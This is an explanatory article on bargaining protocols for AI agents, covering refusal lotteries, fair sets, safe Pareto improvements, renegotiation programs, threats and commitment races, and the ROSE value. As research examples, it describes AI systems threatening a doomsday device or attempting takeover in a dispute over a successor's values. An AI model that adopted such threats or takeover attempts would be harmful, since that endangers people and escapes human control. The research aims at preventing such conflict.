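A responder also has a motive to cheat on the roll. When the roll requires refusing an offer of $4, the responder would still gain $4 by accepting. A proposer who expects the responder to accept anyway will offer $4 every time, so the lottery deters such offers only if the proposer trusts the responder to follow the roll.

*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes how its author tried the method on his employer. Before his annual performance review, he gave his boss a curve showing how likely he was to stay at the company, depending on the result. The probability was 100 percent for the highest rating, 90 percent for an average rating, 70 percent for a below-average one and 50 percent if he was put on an improvement plan. He got the average rating, rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die and stayed.

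He did not show his boss the roll, explaining that after a bad result he would not have wanted to give more notice than necessary while looking for another job. He offered to hash the seed of a random number generator as a check, but his boss thought this unnecessary. He led a risk analytics team at a financial technology company, and one commenter warned that the same approach could permanently damage trust in most other jobs. The case shows that somebody can present such a curve without offending the boss, but it does not show that the curve improved the rating. He had pointed out that a 90 percent chance of staying was better than the industry average, which may have made the penalty look mild.

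A hash is a short fingerprint of a number from which others can't practically recover the number. The employee would give the boss a hash of the seed before the rating and reveal the seed afterwards, so the boss could check that it hadn't changed. The employee could still search beforehand for a seed that gave the result he wanted. To prevent this, the boss can add a number of his own after receiving the hash, and the two numbers together determine the roll.

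The timing of the random draw matters even more when agents can read each other's code. If A generates its roll from a seed in its own code, the roll is the same every time, and B can work it out before making an offer. B can then demand the most that A will accept on that roll. With a pie of 10 and a limit of 5/y on the probability that A accepts a demand of y, B takes nearly everything on half of all rolls and between 5 and 10 on the others, for an average of about 8.5. A therefore has to draw its random number after B's offer is fixed, from a source that neither agent can predict or influence.

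## Proofs of what such protocols guarantee

Most of the rules described so far rest on examples in which two agents divide a single pie, but two formal results cover more general games. In *Cooperative Oracles* (2017), Scott Garrabrant proved that if the players' ideas of exploitation meet certain conditions, there is at least one outcome that none of them objects to, even when those ideas are very different. DiGiovanni and colleagues set out to prove that each player, acting only on its own beliefs, has a reason to adopt a protocol that limits the damage when bargaining fails.

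### Fair sets and a fixed point

Garrabrant considers a game with any number of players, each of which assigns a probability to each of its available actions. An outcome is the list of all players' probabilities. Each player has a fair set, which contains the outcomes in which it does not feel exploited. This set concerns only exploitation of that player, so it may include outcomes in which the player exploits others.

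Not every set of outcomes will do. For each outcome, there must be a rule that determines which choices of its own the player would find acceptable. The fair set then consists of the outcomes in which the player's actual choice is an acceptable one. The rule has to meet three conditions:

- Whatever the others do, the player has at least one acceptable choice.
- Any mixture of two acceptable choices is also acceptable.
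- Acceptable choices don't vanish abruptly. If a series of outcomes approaches a limit, and an acceptable choice for each of them approaches a limit too, that limiting choice is acceptable in the limiting outcome.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other player 2. If A cooperates with probability p and B with probability q, A's expected payoff is 2q − p and B's is 2p − q. Suppose also that A counts as exploited whenever B's expected payoff is higher than A's, which happens when p > q. A's acceptable choice is then to keep p if p ≤ q and otherwise lower it to q. This choice is always available to A and changes continuously with p and q, so A's fair set qualifies.

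The three conditions come from Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. Suppose that a rule assigns a set of outcomes to every outcome of the game, and that these sets are never empty, contain all mixtures of their members and don't change abruptly. By the theorem, some outcome then belongs to the set assigned to it. Garrabrant's rule assigns to each outcome every combination of choices that the players would find acceptable there. In the outcome that the theorem supplies, each player is therefore already making a choice that it finds acceptable, so the outcome lies in every player's fair set.

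The fair sets usually share many outcomes, and Garrabrant's procedure picks one that is Pareto-optimal among them. To prove that one exists, he keeps only the shared outcomes with the highest payoff for the first player, then among those the ones with the highest payoff for the second, and so on. Any outcome that remains is Pareto-optimal, because a shared outcome that was better for one player and no worse for the others would have replaced it when he compared that player's payoffs.

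### Two players who both claim too much

Garrabrant's second example is the concession schedule mentioned earlier, in which each player claims 1.1, allows the other 0.8 and uses a penalty rate of 0.1. In this game, a player gets 1.1 by cooperating only 90 percent of the time while the other always cooperates. A accepts an outcome if

0.8 − (2p − q) ≥ 0.1 × (1.1 − (2q − p))

The left side is how far B falls below 0.8, and the right side is a tenth of how far A falls below 1.1. The condition simplifies to p ≤ (40q + 23)/70. B's condition is the same with p and q exchanged. The outcomes that satisfy both form a kite, with its best point for both players where the two conditions hold exactly:

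p = q = 23/30

Both players cooperate about 77 percent of the time (p ≈ 0.77), so each expects a payoff of 2p − p, or about 0.77. Full cooperation would give each player 1.

The example also shows what happens when a fair set breaks the first condition. At a penalty rate of 0.8, A would object even to mutual defection. Both players get 0 there, which puts A 1.1 below its claim, so A allows B at most 0.8 − 0.88 = −0.08, less than the 0 B gets. If B always defects, A has no acceptable choice, and the theorem no longer applies. If both players use this rate, no outcome satisfies both of them. The highest rate at which A accepts mutual defection is 8/11, or about 0.73.

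When the conditions are met, the theorem guarantees at least one outcome that both players accept, but that outcome may be no better than the fallback. Suppose each player always defects unless the other is certain to cooperate, and even then cooperates at most 90 percent of the time. This policy of flat refusal satisfies all three conditions, but the only outcome both players accept is mutual defection.

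### When several outcomes are equally good

In the third example, A again objects only to B getting more than A does. B always cooperates and considers an outcome fair whenever it does so. Since q is 1, p can't exceed it, so A accepts everything that B accepts. A then gets 2 − p and B gets 2p − 1. These payoffs run from (1, 1), if A always cooperates, to (2, −1), if A always defects. Every outcome in between is Pareto-optimal, because A can gain only if B loses.

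Garrabrant allows an arbitrary choice among such outcomes, but the choice matters a lot to B, which does worse at (2, −1) than under mutual defection. B could protect itself by adopting A's fair set, since full cooperation would then be the only Pareto-optimal outcome.

An arbitrary choice can also hurt a player who claims a lot. Suppose A has the fair set from the second example and meets a player who always defects and considers that fair. A's condition still lets it cooperate up to 23/70, or about 33 percent, of the time. At that maximum, A expects −0.33 and the defector 0.66. Every outcome from there to mutual defection is Pareto-optimal, so the procedure may pick the one in which A cooperates most and gets nothing in return. A's fair set lacks the second part of the 2013 whiteboard condition, under which an agent does worse than the fallback only if the other side does too. Adding it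 here means requiring p ≤ 2q. The fair set then still meets Kakutani's conditions, and A defects against the defector.

A reader suggested repeatedly applying the players' ideas of fairness to the remaining outcomes until the set stops shrinking. The reply was that the proof requires players who can rule out outcomes by changing their own actions. Once only the Pareto-optimal outcomes remain, a player can no longer change its action freely without leaving the set.

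The proof also takes the fair sets as given. It does not show that any player has a reason to choose a set that concedes anything. DiGiovanni and colleagues tried to supply such a reason.

### Improvements that are safe

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the safe Pareto improvement in 2022, a change to the way players bargain that leaves every player at least as well off as before, whatever strategies they started with. Macé and colleagues give the example of two parties that would otherwise fight over a territory. The parties agree in advance that, if talks fail, a lottery will award the territory to each side with the probability that it would have won the war. Their demands and their chances of getting the territory stay the same, but neither suffers the harm of fighting.

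Oesterheld and Conitzer consider players who send delegates to bargain for them and can't assign probabilities to what the delegates will do. DiGiovanni and colleagues instead study players who do assign such probabilities and maximize expected utility. In their program games, each player submits the program it expects to do best given its beliefs about what the other will submit. Because those beliefs may be wrong, two players can each choose sensibly given their beliefs and still end up in a conflict that neither wanted.

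These protocols aim to secure at least the Pareto meet minimum, which gives each player its payoff from the Pareto-efficient outcome it likes least. In the meeting example from an earlier section, the efficient outcomes are worth (3, 1) and (1, 3), so the Pareto meet minimum is (1, 1). The assistants could have got this by choosing the third slot, but they got (0, 0).

The bound helps only in games where a breakdown can leave an agent worse off than giving in completely. It doesn't help when two agents divide a pie of 100 and get nothing if they disagree, because each agent's least favorite efficient outcome gives it 0, the same as the fallback. In the four-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the bound is lower than the fallback. A's least favorite efficient outcome, where A always cooperates and B always defects, gives A 0, but A can get 8 by defecting.

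### The Costly War

Macé and colleagues describe two nations, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that can divide a territory worth 100 however they like. If they fail to agree, they fight a war that leaves each with an expected payoff of −50. The worst efficient outcome for either nation is to give up the whole territory and get 0, so the Pareto meet minimum is (0, 0).

The nations have to commit to their strategies without communicating. Aliceland may believe that Bobbesia will very probably concede, but only to a nation that demands the entire territory and threatens war otherwise. Aliceland then does best to make that demand and threat. If Bobbesia believes the same about Aliceland, both demand everything and go to war.

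Now suppose the nations can change the game through two commitments. Each proposes a less destructive fallback, which replaces war if the other proposes the same one. Each also commits to a way of bargaining that it will follow whether or not the fallback changes. Suppose both propose (0, 0). If their demands are compatible, the new fallback isn't used and they divide the territory as they would have anyway. If their demands conflict, both get 0 instead of −50. Neither nation can lose by proposing (0, 0), given that the proposal doesn't affect how the other bargains.

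A nation that feared its proposal would encourage tougher demands could make the proposal conditional. Aliceland would accept the new fallback only if Bobbesia bargained the same way with the fallback as without it. Aliceland would also have to believe that if Bobbesia refused this condition, it would bargain as it would have without the proposal.

### Programs that renegotiate

To avoid assuming that the players agree to change the game, DiGiovanni and colleagues write the two commitments into each player's program. A renegotiation program contains a default program, which bargains in the ordinary way, and a list of replacements for bad outcomes. It works as follows:

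1. It checks whether the other program is a renegotiation program too. If not, it plays its default.
2. It works out what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. If both programs would replace that result with the same improvement, it plays its part in the improvement. Otherwise, it plays its part in the original result.

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives an example in which two AI systems negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a 50 percent share. The other demands 80 percent and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. When they use renegotiation programs, both make the same demands, but if the demands conflict, both propose that each side attempt a takeover without any doomsday device, which is still a conflict but a less destructive one.

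A renegotiation program gives a player at least as high an expected payoff as its default would, whatever the player believes about the other player's program, provided that no program treats it worse merely because it is willing to renegotiate. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, or proposes a different improvement, the result is the same as under the default. If the proposals match, the renegotiation program does at least as well.

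The players can still propose different improvements, and then nothing changes. In the Costly War, Aliceland might propose a fallback of (30, 10) and Bobbesia one of (10, 30), and they would go to war even though each prefers the other's proposal to fighting. The players therefore have the same problem agreeing on an improvement that they had agreeing on a division.

### Offering sets instead of single outcomes

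DiGiovanni and colleagues deal with this by letting each program name a set of improvements it would accept. A selection rule then picks an outcome that is Pareto-efficient within the overlap of the two sets. If the sets don't overlap, the original result stands. A player might, for example, accept every improvement that gives the other side no more than a certain amount. If both players do this, they apply much the same ceilings as Stuart Armstrong's rule.

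A selection rule may favor Aliceland or Bobbesia, but DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that the players don't need to bargain over it, because a player can make up for an unfavorable rule by offering a different set. If two players would have reached (60, 40) under one rule, they can reach it under any other by both offering only (60, 40). They still have to settle on the same rule, but this is more a matter of coordination than of dividing something between them.

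Sets alone don't guarantee the Pareto meet minimum. Suppose Aliceland might face either of two Bobbesian programs. Against the first, Aliceland's set leads to (40, −10). Against the second, the sets don't overlap and the result is war. Adding (0, 0) to Aliceland's set might prevent that war. But if the first program also accepts (0, 0), the selection rule may now pick (0, 0), and Aliceland gets 0 instead of 40. If Aliceland thinks it will probably face the first program, it won't add (0, 0).

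The solution is a set that depends on the other program. Aliceland's program can read the other program and offer (0, 0) only where the result would otherwise be war. DiGiovanni and colleagues specify exactly what a player should add to its set, and call this addition the player's Pareto meet projection. The player's program first works out what outcome the sets would lead to without any addition. For each side, it then takes the higher of that side's payoff in this outcome and its payoff at the Pareto meet minimum. It adds every outcome that gives the other side exactly its higher amount and gives the player at least its own.

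| Outcome without additions | Aliceland adds | Bobbesia adds | Outcome in both additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−50, −50) | (0, 0) to (100, 0) | (0, 0) to (0, 100) | (0, 0) |
| (40, −10) | (40, 0) to (100, 0) | (40, 0) to (40, 60) | (40, 0) |

Both nations now get at least 0 in either case, and Aliceland keeps the 40 it would have had against the more accommodating program. In general, the two projections always share a point that gives each side at least its payoff at the Pareto meet minimum.

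Aliceland doesn't add anything more generous, because that might change how Bobbesia bargains. Every outcome in the first row of Aliceland's addition gives Bobbesia 0, the same as surrendering. If Aliceland also offered (60, 20), Bobbesia could shrink its own set to guarantee itself the 20, excluding outcomes that Aliceland prefers.

### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem states that any program that might leave a player below the Pareto meet minimum has an extended version, with the projection added, that the player likes at least as much. If all players use extended versions, all of them get at least the minimum. The result holds for any number of players and needs no shared idea of fairness, but it does rest on several assumptions:

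- The players have complete information, which includes knowing which programs the others could submit.
- They choose their programs independently and can make credible commitments that depend on each other's.
- No player expects pointless punishment. Each believes that the others won't shrink their sets in response to the projection, except that they may add some of the same outcomes themselves.
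- The selection rule is transitive. If the players add outcomes that are at least as good for everyone as the current choice, the new choice must also be at least as good for everyone.

The last assumption prevents either nation from ending up worse off when both add their projections. Suppose that the current outcome is (40, −10) and both nations add theirs. Without this assumption, the rule might use the larger overlap to select an outcome that is better for Aliceland but leaves Bobbesia below −10, in which case Bobbesia would have done better to add nothing.

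The theorem also shows only that adding the projection never lowers a player's expected payoff, so a player who expects it to make no difference might leave it out. Much the same argument shows that a player never loses by adding just its own favorite outcome. But if Aliceland added only (100, 0) and Bobbesia only (0, 100), their sets would still not overlap and they would go to war. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore assume that a player who is indifferent between two programs picks the one that accepts more improvements. This seems reasonable for players who would rather avoid a war when they lose nothing by doing so, but it is an additional assumption about them.

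### Why the bound is no higher

Aliceland and Bobbesia would both prefer (50, 50) to (0, 0), but each is guaranteed only what it would get by surrendering. The guarantee is no stronger because some beliefs that are consistent with the assumptions give the players no reason to offer more. Suppose Aliceland is almost certain that Bobbesia will propose (100, 0) as the new fallback. Aliceland then does best to propose (100, 0) as well, and to refuse any deal that gives it less.

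Bobbesia might propose (100, 0), Aliceland's favorite outcome, if it expected its own aggressive demands to succeed in most cases and to fail only against an Aliceland that insisted on everything. It would then have little to lose by making this proposal. But if Bobbesia has the same expectations as Aliceland, with the roles reversed, each nation proposes its own favorite outcome and they get no more than (0, 0).

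More rounds of renegotiation don't necessarily help, even when every round has to make both players better off. Suppose there are ten rounds, starting from (0, 0). Aliceland expects Bobbesia to allow it up to about 10 in the first round, 20 in the second and so on, reaching 99 in the last, as long as it concedes a little each time. Its best plan is to concede as little as possible, say 0.1 per round. If Bobbesia has the same expectations of Aliceland, it does the same, and after ten small improvements they finish at (1, 1). DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that this can happen with any number of rounds, and that the players can end up arbitrarily close to the Pareto meet minimum.

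The players in these examples are badly mistaken about each other. Matthew Rabin in 1994 and Vasco Santos in 2000 had already shown that players get at least the Pareto meet minimum in equilibrium, where each knows the other's strategy. The newer theorem is meant to cover players who don't know each other's strategies, including those with very optimistic beliefs, so it can't guarantee much.

### Comparison with the 2013 proposals

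Macé and colleagues relate the Pareto meet minimum to the proposals that Yudkowsky and Armstrong made in 2013. They write that Yudkowsky's procedure also guarantees this minimum if everyone uses it, but that he didn't prove each player would prefer to use it. Their paper is meant to provide that proof.

The first half of the comparison is accurate for Armstrong's rule, which gives each agent the lower of its payoffs at the two fair points. Both points are Pareto-efficient, so neither can give an agent less than the efficient outcome it likes least. A schedule with a penalty can give an agent less than that. If Aliceland and Bobbesia both claim 70 and use a penalty rate of 0.5, each ends up at −10 in the linear model, 80 below its claim. They would have to stop conceding at (0, 0) to stay above the bound.

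The reasoning behind DiGiovanni's newer approach is similar to Yudkowsky's. DiGiovanni explains that an agent creates no perverse incentive if it falls back only to improvements that are no better for the other side than conceding everything, and refers to Yudkowsky for comparison. Yudkowsky's version requires the other side to end up with less than the agent considers fair. Conceding everything is a benchmark that agents can recognize without agreeing about fairness, but it is usually worth very little to the side that concedes.

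### The flaw in the incentive argument

Lukas Finnveden found a problem with the assumption about pointless punishment. DiGiovanni and colleagues had argued that Bobbesia has no reason to bargain harder against a program that adds the projection, because none of the added outcomes is better for Bobbesia than surrendering. But Aliceland's program makes this offer to every program that renegotiates in the same way, however aggressively it bargains, so Bobbesia loses less if it tries to get more and fails.

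For example, suppose Bobbesia can either accept a deal of (60, 40) or hold out for (20, 80), and believes that Aliceland will give in with probability c. If failure means war, holding out is worth 80c − 50(1 − c) to Bobbesia, which is more than 40 only if c is above 69 percent. If Aliceland's program always falls back to (0, 0) instead, holding out is worth 80c, which is more than 40 whenever c is above 50 percent.

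At a probability of 60 percent, Bobbesia would accept the deal if it feared war, giving Aliceland 60, and hold out if it did not, giving Aliceland an average of 12. Bobbesia profits from the punishment, so it isn't pointless, and Aliceland would have done better without the projection.

The proposed fix is for Aliceland's program to add the projection only if Bobbesia's program bargains no harder against it than it otherwise would. If Bobbesia held out for 80, it would then face war again, so holding out would be worthwhile only above 69 percent.

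In the agenda, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published in April 2026, DiGiovanni writes that the algorithm "should be reworked" because its unconditional offer "invites exploitation". He says the conditional version seems straightforward but still needs to be confirmed as formally sound. Players who face the algorithm as published have good reason to doubt one of the assumptions, though Finnveden did not dispute that the bound follows from them. So the bound still holds among agents that all add the projection, but the argument that each of them would choose to do so is incomplete.

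The agenda also mentions an objection by Finnveden and James Faville, which a conditional offer might not resolve. An agent that studies its opponent closely and adapts to it is easier to exploit, so some agents may deliberately look only at crude features, such as whether the opponent is willing to use safe Pareto improvements. An agent that refuses to use them could then demand more from every agent that is willing to, without checking how any particular program would respond.

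A conditional offer also requires more transparency than an unconditional one, because Aliceland's program must verify how Bobbesia's program would have treated a slightly different version of Aliceland's program. DiGiovanni plans to study whether some kinds of safe Pareto improvement can do without this check. He also wants to relax the assumption that agents commit independently. Unpublished work suggests that the core of the argument holds without that assumption, though he says this needs closer examination.

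Even with a conditional offer, agents may be able to raise their demands before renegotiation starts. Suppose an agent demands 60 percent whether or not its opponent agrees to renegotiate. It may have chosen 60 percent only because it expected most opponents to agree, and would have demanded 50 percent if it had known that this one would refuse. If the opponent does refuse, the two are more likely to end up in the original conflict than if the agent had never known about safe Pareto improvements. Researchers disagree about whether opponents should insist on ruling this out too.

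A later post from 2026, listed on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, returns to why an agent might prefer to opt out. It names three obstacles: the incentive to make higher demands, the danger of signaling something about one's aggressiveness, and the problem of choosing among improvements. The post sets out conditions under which each can be overcome.

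## Whether refusing an unfair offer is a threat

Every rule described so far requires an agent to reject some deals that would leave it better off than the fallback. Under Yudkowsky's definition, an unexploitable agent must also not give in to blackmail. In July 2026, a writer on the web forum LessWrong used an ultimatum game over $10 to argue that these two requirements conflict.

Suppose the proposer plans to keep $9 and offer $1, and it only wants money and doesn't mean to hurt anyone. The responder then announces that it will refuse any offer below $5, which would leave both with nothing. Refusing would cost the responder money, and it made the announcement only because it expected the proposer to give in. The writer compared this to someone who threatens to leave a partner over a load of dishes. If the partner should ignore that threat, why should the proposer raise its offer to $5?

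The argument has three premises:

1. A responder should refuse unfair offers and let proposers know that it will.
2. Nobody should make threats or give in to them.
3. Announcing that one will refuse unfair offers is a threat.

If all three are true, the responder has to make a threat it is forbidden to make, and a proposer that offers $5 in response is wrong to give in.

One reader objected to the advice to refuse, arguing that if the proposer knows nothing about the responder and never meets it again, turning down $2 costs the responder $2 and changes nothing. The writer answered that proposers don't have to be perfect predictors, since people also guess each other's policies and play repeatedly. Refusing therefore makes sense for agents whose code or reputation others can see. Refusing at random doesn't avoid the conflict, because a responder that accepts $4 only five times in six still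 costs the proposer $1 and itself 67 cents on average, compared with always accepting.

The ban on giving in is too strong. Against a responder that demands $8, a proposer that never gives in gets nothing. A proposer that uses the proposer's lottery described earlier, offering $8 slightly less than five times in eight, gets about $1.25 on average, and the responder still gains nothing by demanding more than $5.

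Mikhail Samin, who defends this approach, applies it to Chicken, a game in which two drivers head toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve. In his version, a driver who goes straight gets 5 if the other swerves and loses 100 if they crash. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves gives each driver 2 on average. Against a driver committed to going straight, Samin would swerve about 97 percent of the time, so that driver would average slightly less than the coin toss gives. The better rule is to give in rarely enough that the other driver gains nothing by making the threat.

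But this rule needs a benchmark of fairness. The proposer always gives in to a demand for $5, and gives in to a demand for $8 only five times in eight, because it treats $5 as fair. A proposer that treated $1 as fair could apply the same rule and give in to a demand for $5 only one time in five.

### Three ways to define a threat

Game theorists usually define a threat as a commitment to respond to some action in a way that leaves both sides worse off than if the commitment weren't carried out. Under this definition, an agent would carry out a threat only to influence others. A promise is a commitment to reward the other side even though doing so leaves the agent worse off. In the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) treats both threats and promises as conditional strategic moves that can deter or compel an action.

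An eviction notice usually isn't a threat in this sense. The landlord would rather have a new tenant than one who never pays, so he would evict a non-payer even if doing so influenced nobody. The tenant also benefits from receiving the notice. The target of a threat, by contrast, would be better off if it couldn't receive threats, since then nobody would make any. The same words can be either a warning or a threat. A company that tells a supplier to cut its prices by 5 percent is giving a warning if it has found a cheaper supplier, and making a threat if it hasn't.

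A mugger who would rather not shoot, because the noise would bring the police, is making a threat. If he would prefer to shoot anyone who resists, the definition puts him in the same class as the landlord, which seems wrong. One remedy is to consider why he went out with a gun. He did so only because he expected people to hand over their money, so the threat began when he set out.

The responder that insists on $5 also makes a threat under this definition, because it would take $4 if its refusal influenced nobody. So does the responder that demands $8. Comparing how much each side loses doesn't distinguish these responders from the mugger either. A responder that refuses $7 because it demanded $8 loses more than the proposer does, but Slantchev rejects the common argument that a credible threat must hurt its target more than the agent carrying it out. A ban on threats in this sense would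 forbid an agent from holding out for anything. It would also apply to a proposer that could make a second offer but refused to improve on $1.

Another approach compares the threatened act with a default. If the default is that the two sides never met, the mugger's threatened act would leave his victim worse off than the default, while a responder's refusal would not leave the proposer worse off. The July post used a different default, in which the proposer keeps $9 because nobody has committed to anything. Compared with that default, refusal makes the proposer worse off, so it counts as an attack. One participant in the discussion doubted that anyone had found a solid formal way to pick the default. Even if everyone accepts "no deal" as the default, the comparison doesn't distinguish a responder that demands $5 from one that demands $8, since both only threaten to walk away.

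The distinction that gives the answers most people want is whether the agent seeks more than its fair share.

| Case | Acts only to influence the other | Leaves the other worse off than no deal | Seeks more than a fair share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord evicting for unpaid fair rent | No | No | No |
| Mugger who would rather not shoot | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Responder demanding $5 of $10 | Yes | No | No |
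| Responder demanding $8 of $10 | Yes | No | Yes |

This last test assumes a fair point, so it can't help anyone find one. It is circular to say that $8 is unfair because demanding it is a threat, and that demanding it is a threat because $8 is unfair. If A thinks an even split is fair and B thinks B should get $5.50, each is making a threat by the other's standard. Some participants proposed relying on what the wider culture considers legitimate, or on which consequences make society better to live in. These standards might settle the question between two people who share a culture, but a designer would have to supply them to a bargaining agent. Another participant thought that a proposer with a debt that only $8 could clear might be justified in insisting on $8, so even an equal split of $10 is open to dispute.

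The default test also depends on knowing who is entitled to what. The landlord's case is clear only because he owns the apartment. If it were unclear who had the right to live there, it would be unclear whether eviction takes something from the tenant or merely ends a favor.

The contradiction in the July post therefore depends on using "threat" in two senses. If a threat is any costly commitment made to influence someone, announcing a refusal is a threat, but then there is no good reason to avoid all threats. If a threat is an attempt to get more than one's fair share, avoiding threats is sensible, but insisting on $5 isn't a threat. The second definition makes the two pieces of advice consistent for agents that already agree on what is fair.

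### Committing first

The post assumes that the responder announces its policy before the proposer commits to a demand. But the proposer could commit to demanding $9 before it learns anything about the responder's policy, leaving the responder to choose between $1 and nothing. The responder could commit even earlier, so each has a reason to commit first, a situation known as a commitment race.

Samin argues that capable agents would not reward such commitments and so would rarely face them. He assumes that agents follow logical decision theory, under which an agent chooses as if it were setting the result of its reasoning wherever others predict that reasoning. A responder that follows this theory accepts an offer of $4 with the same probability whether the proposer is still flexible, has committed irrevocably, or is a stone with the demand written on it. The order of commitment doesn't matter,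 because the responder can act on the policy it would have wanted to adopt beforehand. A proposer that foresees this gains nothing by committing. If a proposer commits anyway, the responder still gets $4 most of the time.

A reader objected that a driver swerves to avoid a boulder on the road, so agents would profit by becoming as unresponsive as boulders. Agents could also act through an unresponsive representative, as when a company has complaints handled by staff who have no authority to offer refunds. Samin replied that the driver should swerve for natural boulders, but not for those that someone set rolling because drivers swerve. Another participant added that the real opponent is whoever profits from the swerve. However, the driver may be unable to tell the two kinds of boulder apart, and a mistake can be fatal.

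Researchers on conflict between AI systems have a more basic objection. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) considers the advice to commit to a fair demand and reject unfair ones in proportion to their unfairness. This works if the proposer looks at the responder's policy and chooses its best reply. But to avoid exploitation, the responder ignores the proposer's strategy, and the proposer has the same reason to ignore the responder's. The proposer may expect many agents to give in to a demand they can't influence, and so demand more.

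If most responders use the lottery in Arbital's entry, the proposer doesn't need to be very optimistic to demand $9 instead of $5. The higher demand earns more on average once about one responder in 140 always gives in. If the other responders always refused instead of using the lottery, more than five ninths of all responders would have to give in for the higher demand to earn more.

The advice would also work if nearly all capable agents adopted it. DiGiovanni gives several reasons to doubt that they will. Agents may face high-stakes bargaining before they are very capable. Two agents with the same decision theory can still model a situation differently or attend to different evidence about each other. And the most effective way to bargain depends on the opponents an agent has met, so agents with different histories may learn different methods.

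Some writers hope that "updateless" agents would avoid the race to commit first. Such an agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned certain facts, so it can ignore information that would weaken its bargaining position. This may prevent careless commitments, such as those of an agent that had never considered an impartial compromise. But two updateless agents that ignore each other's demands are again playing Chicken with simultaneous moves, and each has a reason to go straight if it initially expected the other to swerve. Even thinking about the opponent can reveal something an agent would rather not have known, so it may commit before it has thought much, when its beliefs are least reliable.

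DiGiovanni applies the same reasoning to the 2013 concession schedule, using an example with a friendly AI and a hostile one called "Clippy". Clippy is confident that the friendly AI will back down without a schedule, and it doesn't mind conflict very much. It refuses to take part because it expects the friendly AI to demand more once a schedule has removed the risk of a damaging conflict. The friendly AI could promise not to raise its demand, but Clippy would have to verify what the friendly AI would have demanded without the schedule, as with the conditional offers in the previous section.

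Samin's argument does show that ignoring early commitments can be stable. If all responders ignore them, no proposer gains by committing to $9. But giving in can be stable too. If all proposers have committed to $9 and won't reconsider, a responder does best to take $1. Since both outcomes can be stable, something other than stability has to favor one over the other.

DiGiovanni acknowledges that fair demands carry less risk, because more kinds of agent will accept them. He expects capable agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, and objects mainly to how confidently people usually argue for this. A commenter who defended the symmetry argument against Samin said that potential targets could also cooperate with one another to refuse threats, but that other factors could favor the threateners. The commenter found neither side's case strong enough to make work on prevention unnecessary.

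Competition could also favor either side. Agents that rely entirely on others giving in will do badly when they meet each other, while agents that always adapt may lose their resources to those that don't. Designers could try to influence which side does better. *Symmetry between two types of anti-threat measures* argues that making agents less vulnerable to threats and making them less inclined or less able to threaten are, at first sight, about equally important. One way to make an agent less vulnerable is to give it a surrogate goal, an extra goal meant to draw threats away from what the agent really values.

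### Making the fair point resistant to threats

If a definition of threats needs a fair point, perhaps threats shouldn't be able to influence how that point is chosen. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, Diffractor looked for a method with this property, starting with the CoCo value, a solution for games in which players can pay each other. The CoCo value uses the hypothetical outcome of each player trying to get as far ahead of the other as possible. The players actually choose the actions with the highest total payoff and split the gain over that hypothetical outcome equally.

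For example, suppose only B has a choice. B's favorite action gives B 40 and A 10, while another action gives B 20 and A 60. In the imagined fight, B takes its favorite action, for a total of 50. The other action raises the total to 80, and splitting the extra 30 equally gives a CoCo value of 25 for A and 55 for B. Now suppose B acquires a weapon that can reduce A's payoff by 100 without affecting its own. The payoffs in the imagined fight become −90 for A and 40 for B, and the CoCo value becomes −25 for A and 105 for B, so B gains 50 without ever using the weapon.

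Diffractor traced the problem to an assumption behind the CoCo value, that having more options never makes a player worse off. The assumption fails in Chicken, where a driver whose car has no steering wheel can count on others to swerve. If someone installs a steering wheel, others will start asking him to swerve half the time. A solution that drops the assumption need not reward players for gaining new ways to do harm.

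The first replacement was a less harsh fallback, in which each player's action is its own best response if talks fail. There is usually more than one such fallback. A commenter also questioned whether the harsher one was unrealistic, since an agent that is free to choose its policy may decide to go straight if bargaining breaks down. The commenter suggested using whatever actually happens when talks fail, but added that nobody observes the outcome of conflicts that the players avoid.

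Diffractor's next proposal was the ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction". For two players, it averages two imagined games, one in which A moves first and one in which B does. The first player chooses an action, assumes that the other would respond with whatever is best for itself, and pays it just enough to do what is best for the total instead. If a different first move would raise the total further, the second player pays for that and keeps the rest of the gain. With M as the highest possible total and S as the most each player can extract when moving first, A's value is

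½(M + S_A − S_B)

In the example, A can get B to take the second action by compensating B for the 20 it loses, so A and B each end up with 40. B's weapon doesn't change this, because it doesn't make B's favorite action worth more to B. A weapon that lowered B's payoff by the same amount whatever B did wouldn't help A either. The total and the payoff that A has to match would both fall by that amount, so A could extract no more than before.

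The same idea applies when two sides have to agree on a division. Suppose two nations can divide a territory worth 100, and war would leave A with −50 and B with −10. The Nash solution gives A only 30, because A has more to lose from war. The ROSE value gives each 50. Under ROSE, each nation's fallback only limits how much the other can ask for, since a nation would rather fight than accept less, so making war even worse for A would not change the division. But some bargaining problems have several ROSE points, and the players would then have to bargain over which to use.

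ROSE is also connected to the 2013 proposals, because two players reach it if each claims what it could get by moving first, then blocks the other from getting more than that claim leaves, and the two then share the wasted value equally. This is only a way to calculate a fair point, since agents that really shared the waste after a dispute would give each other a reason to overclaim. An agent that adopts ROSE can still meet one that prefers the CoCo value. In the example without the weapon, A would then claim 40 and B 55, though only 80 is available.

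Diffractor concedes that ROSE doesn't resist conditional threats, where the harm depends on how the other side responds. Suppose A gets a device that spoils only B's favorite action, lowering that action's value to B from 40 to 10. If A moves first and arms the device, B's best remaining choice is worth 20, so A can extract 60 instead of 40. Averaged over both orders of moving, A now gets 50 and B gets 30. A would get the same from a device that did 1,000 in harm to B, so the gain from a conditional threat depends on what the threatener can extract with it. If both sides develop many such threats, the result approaches a coin toss over who gets everything it wants. In a later comment, Diffractor reported a different candidate that provably handles conditional threats, though much of the work on it was still to be done.

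A commenter raised a simpler problem. A baker has already made a loaf and can either give it to a customer or throw it away. Throwing it away is worth nothing to the baker, so under ROSE the customer pays only a cent, even if the ingredients cost $1. The CoCo value would give the baker half of what the loaf is worth to the customer, because it counts the baker's ability to withhold the bread. ROSE ignores that ability because the baker would throw away good bread only to influence the customer. ROSE therefore treats an ordinary seller's refusal to sell below a certain price the same way it treats B's weapon.

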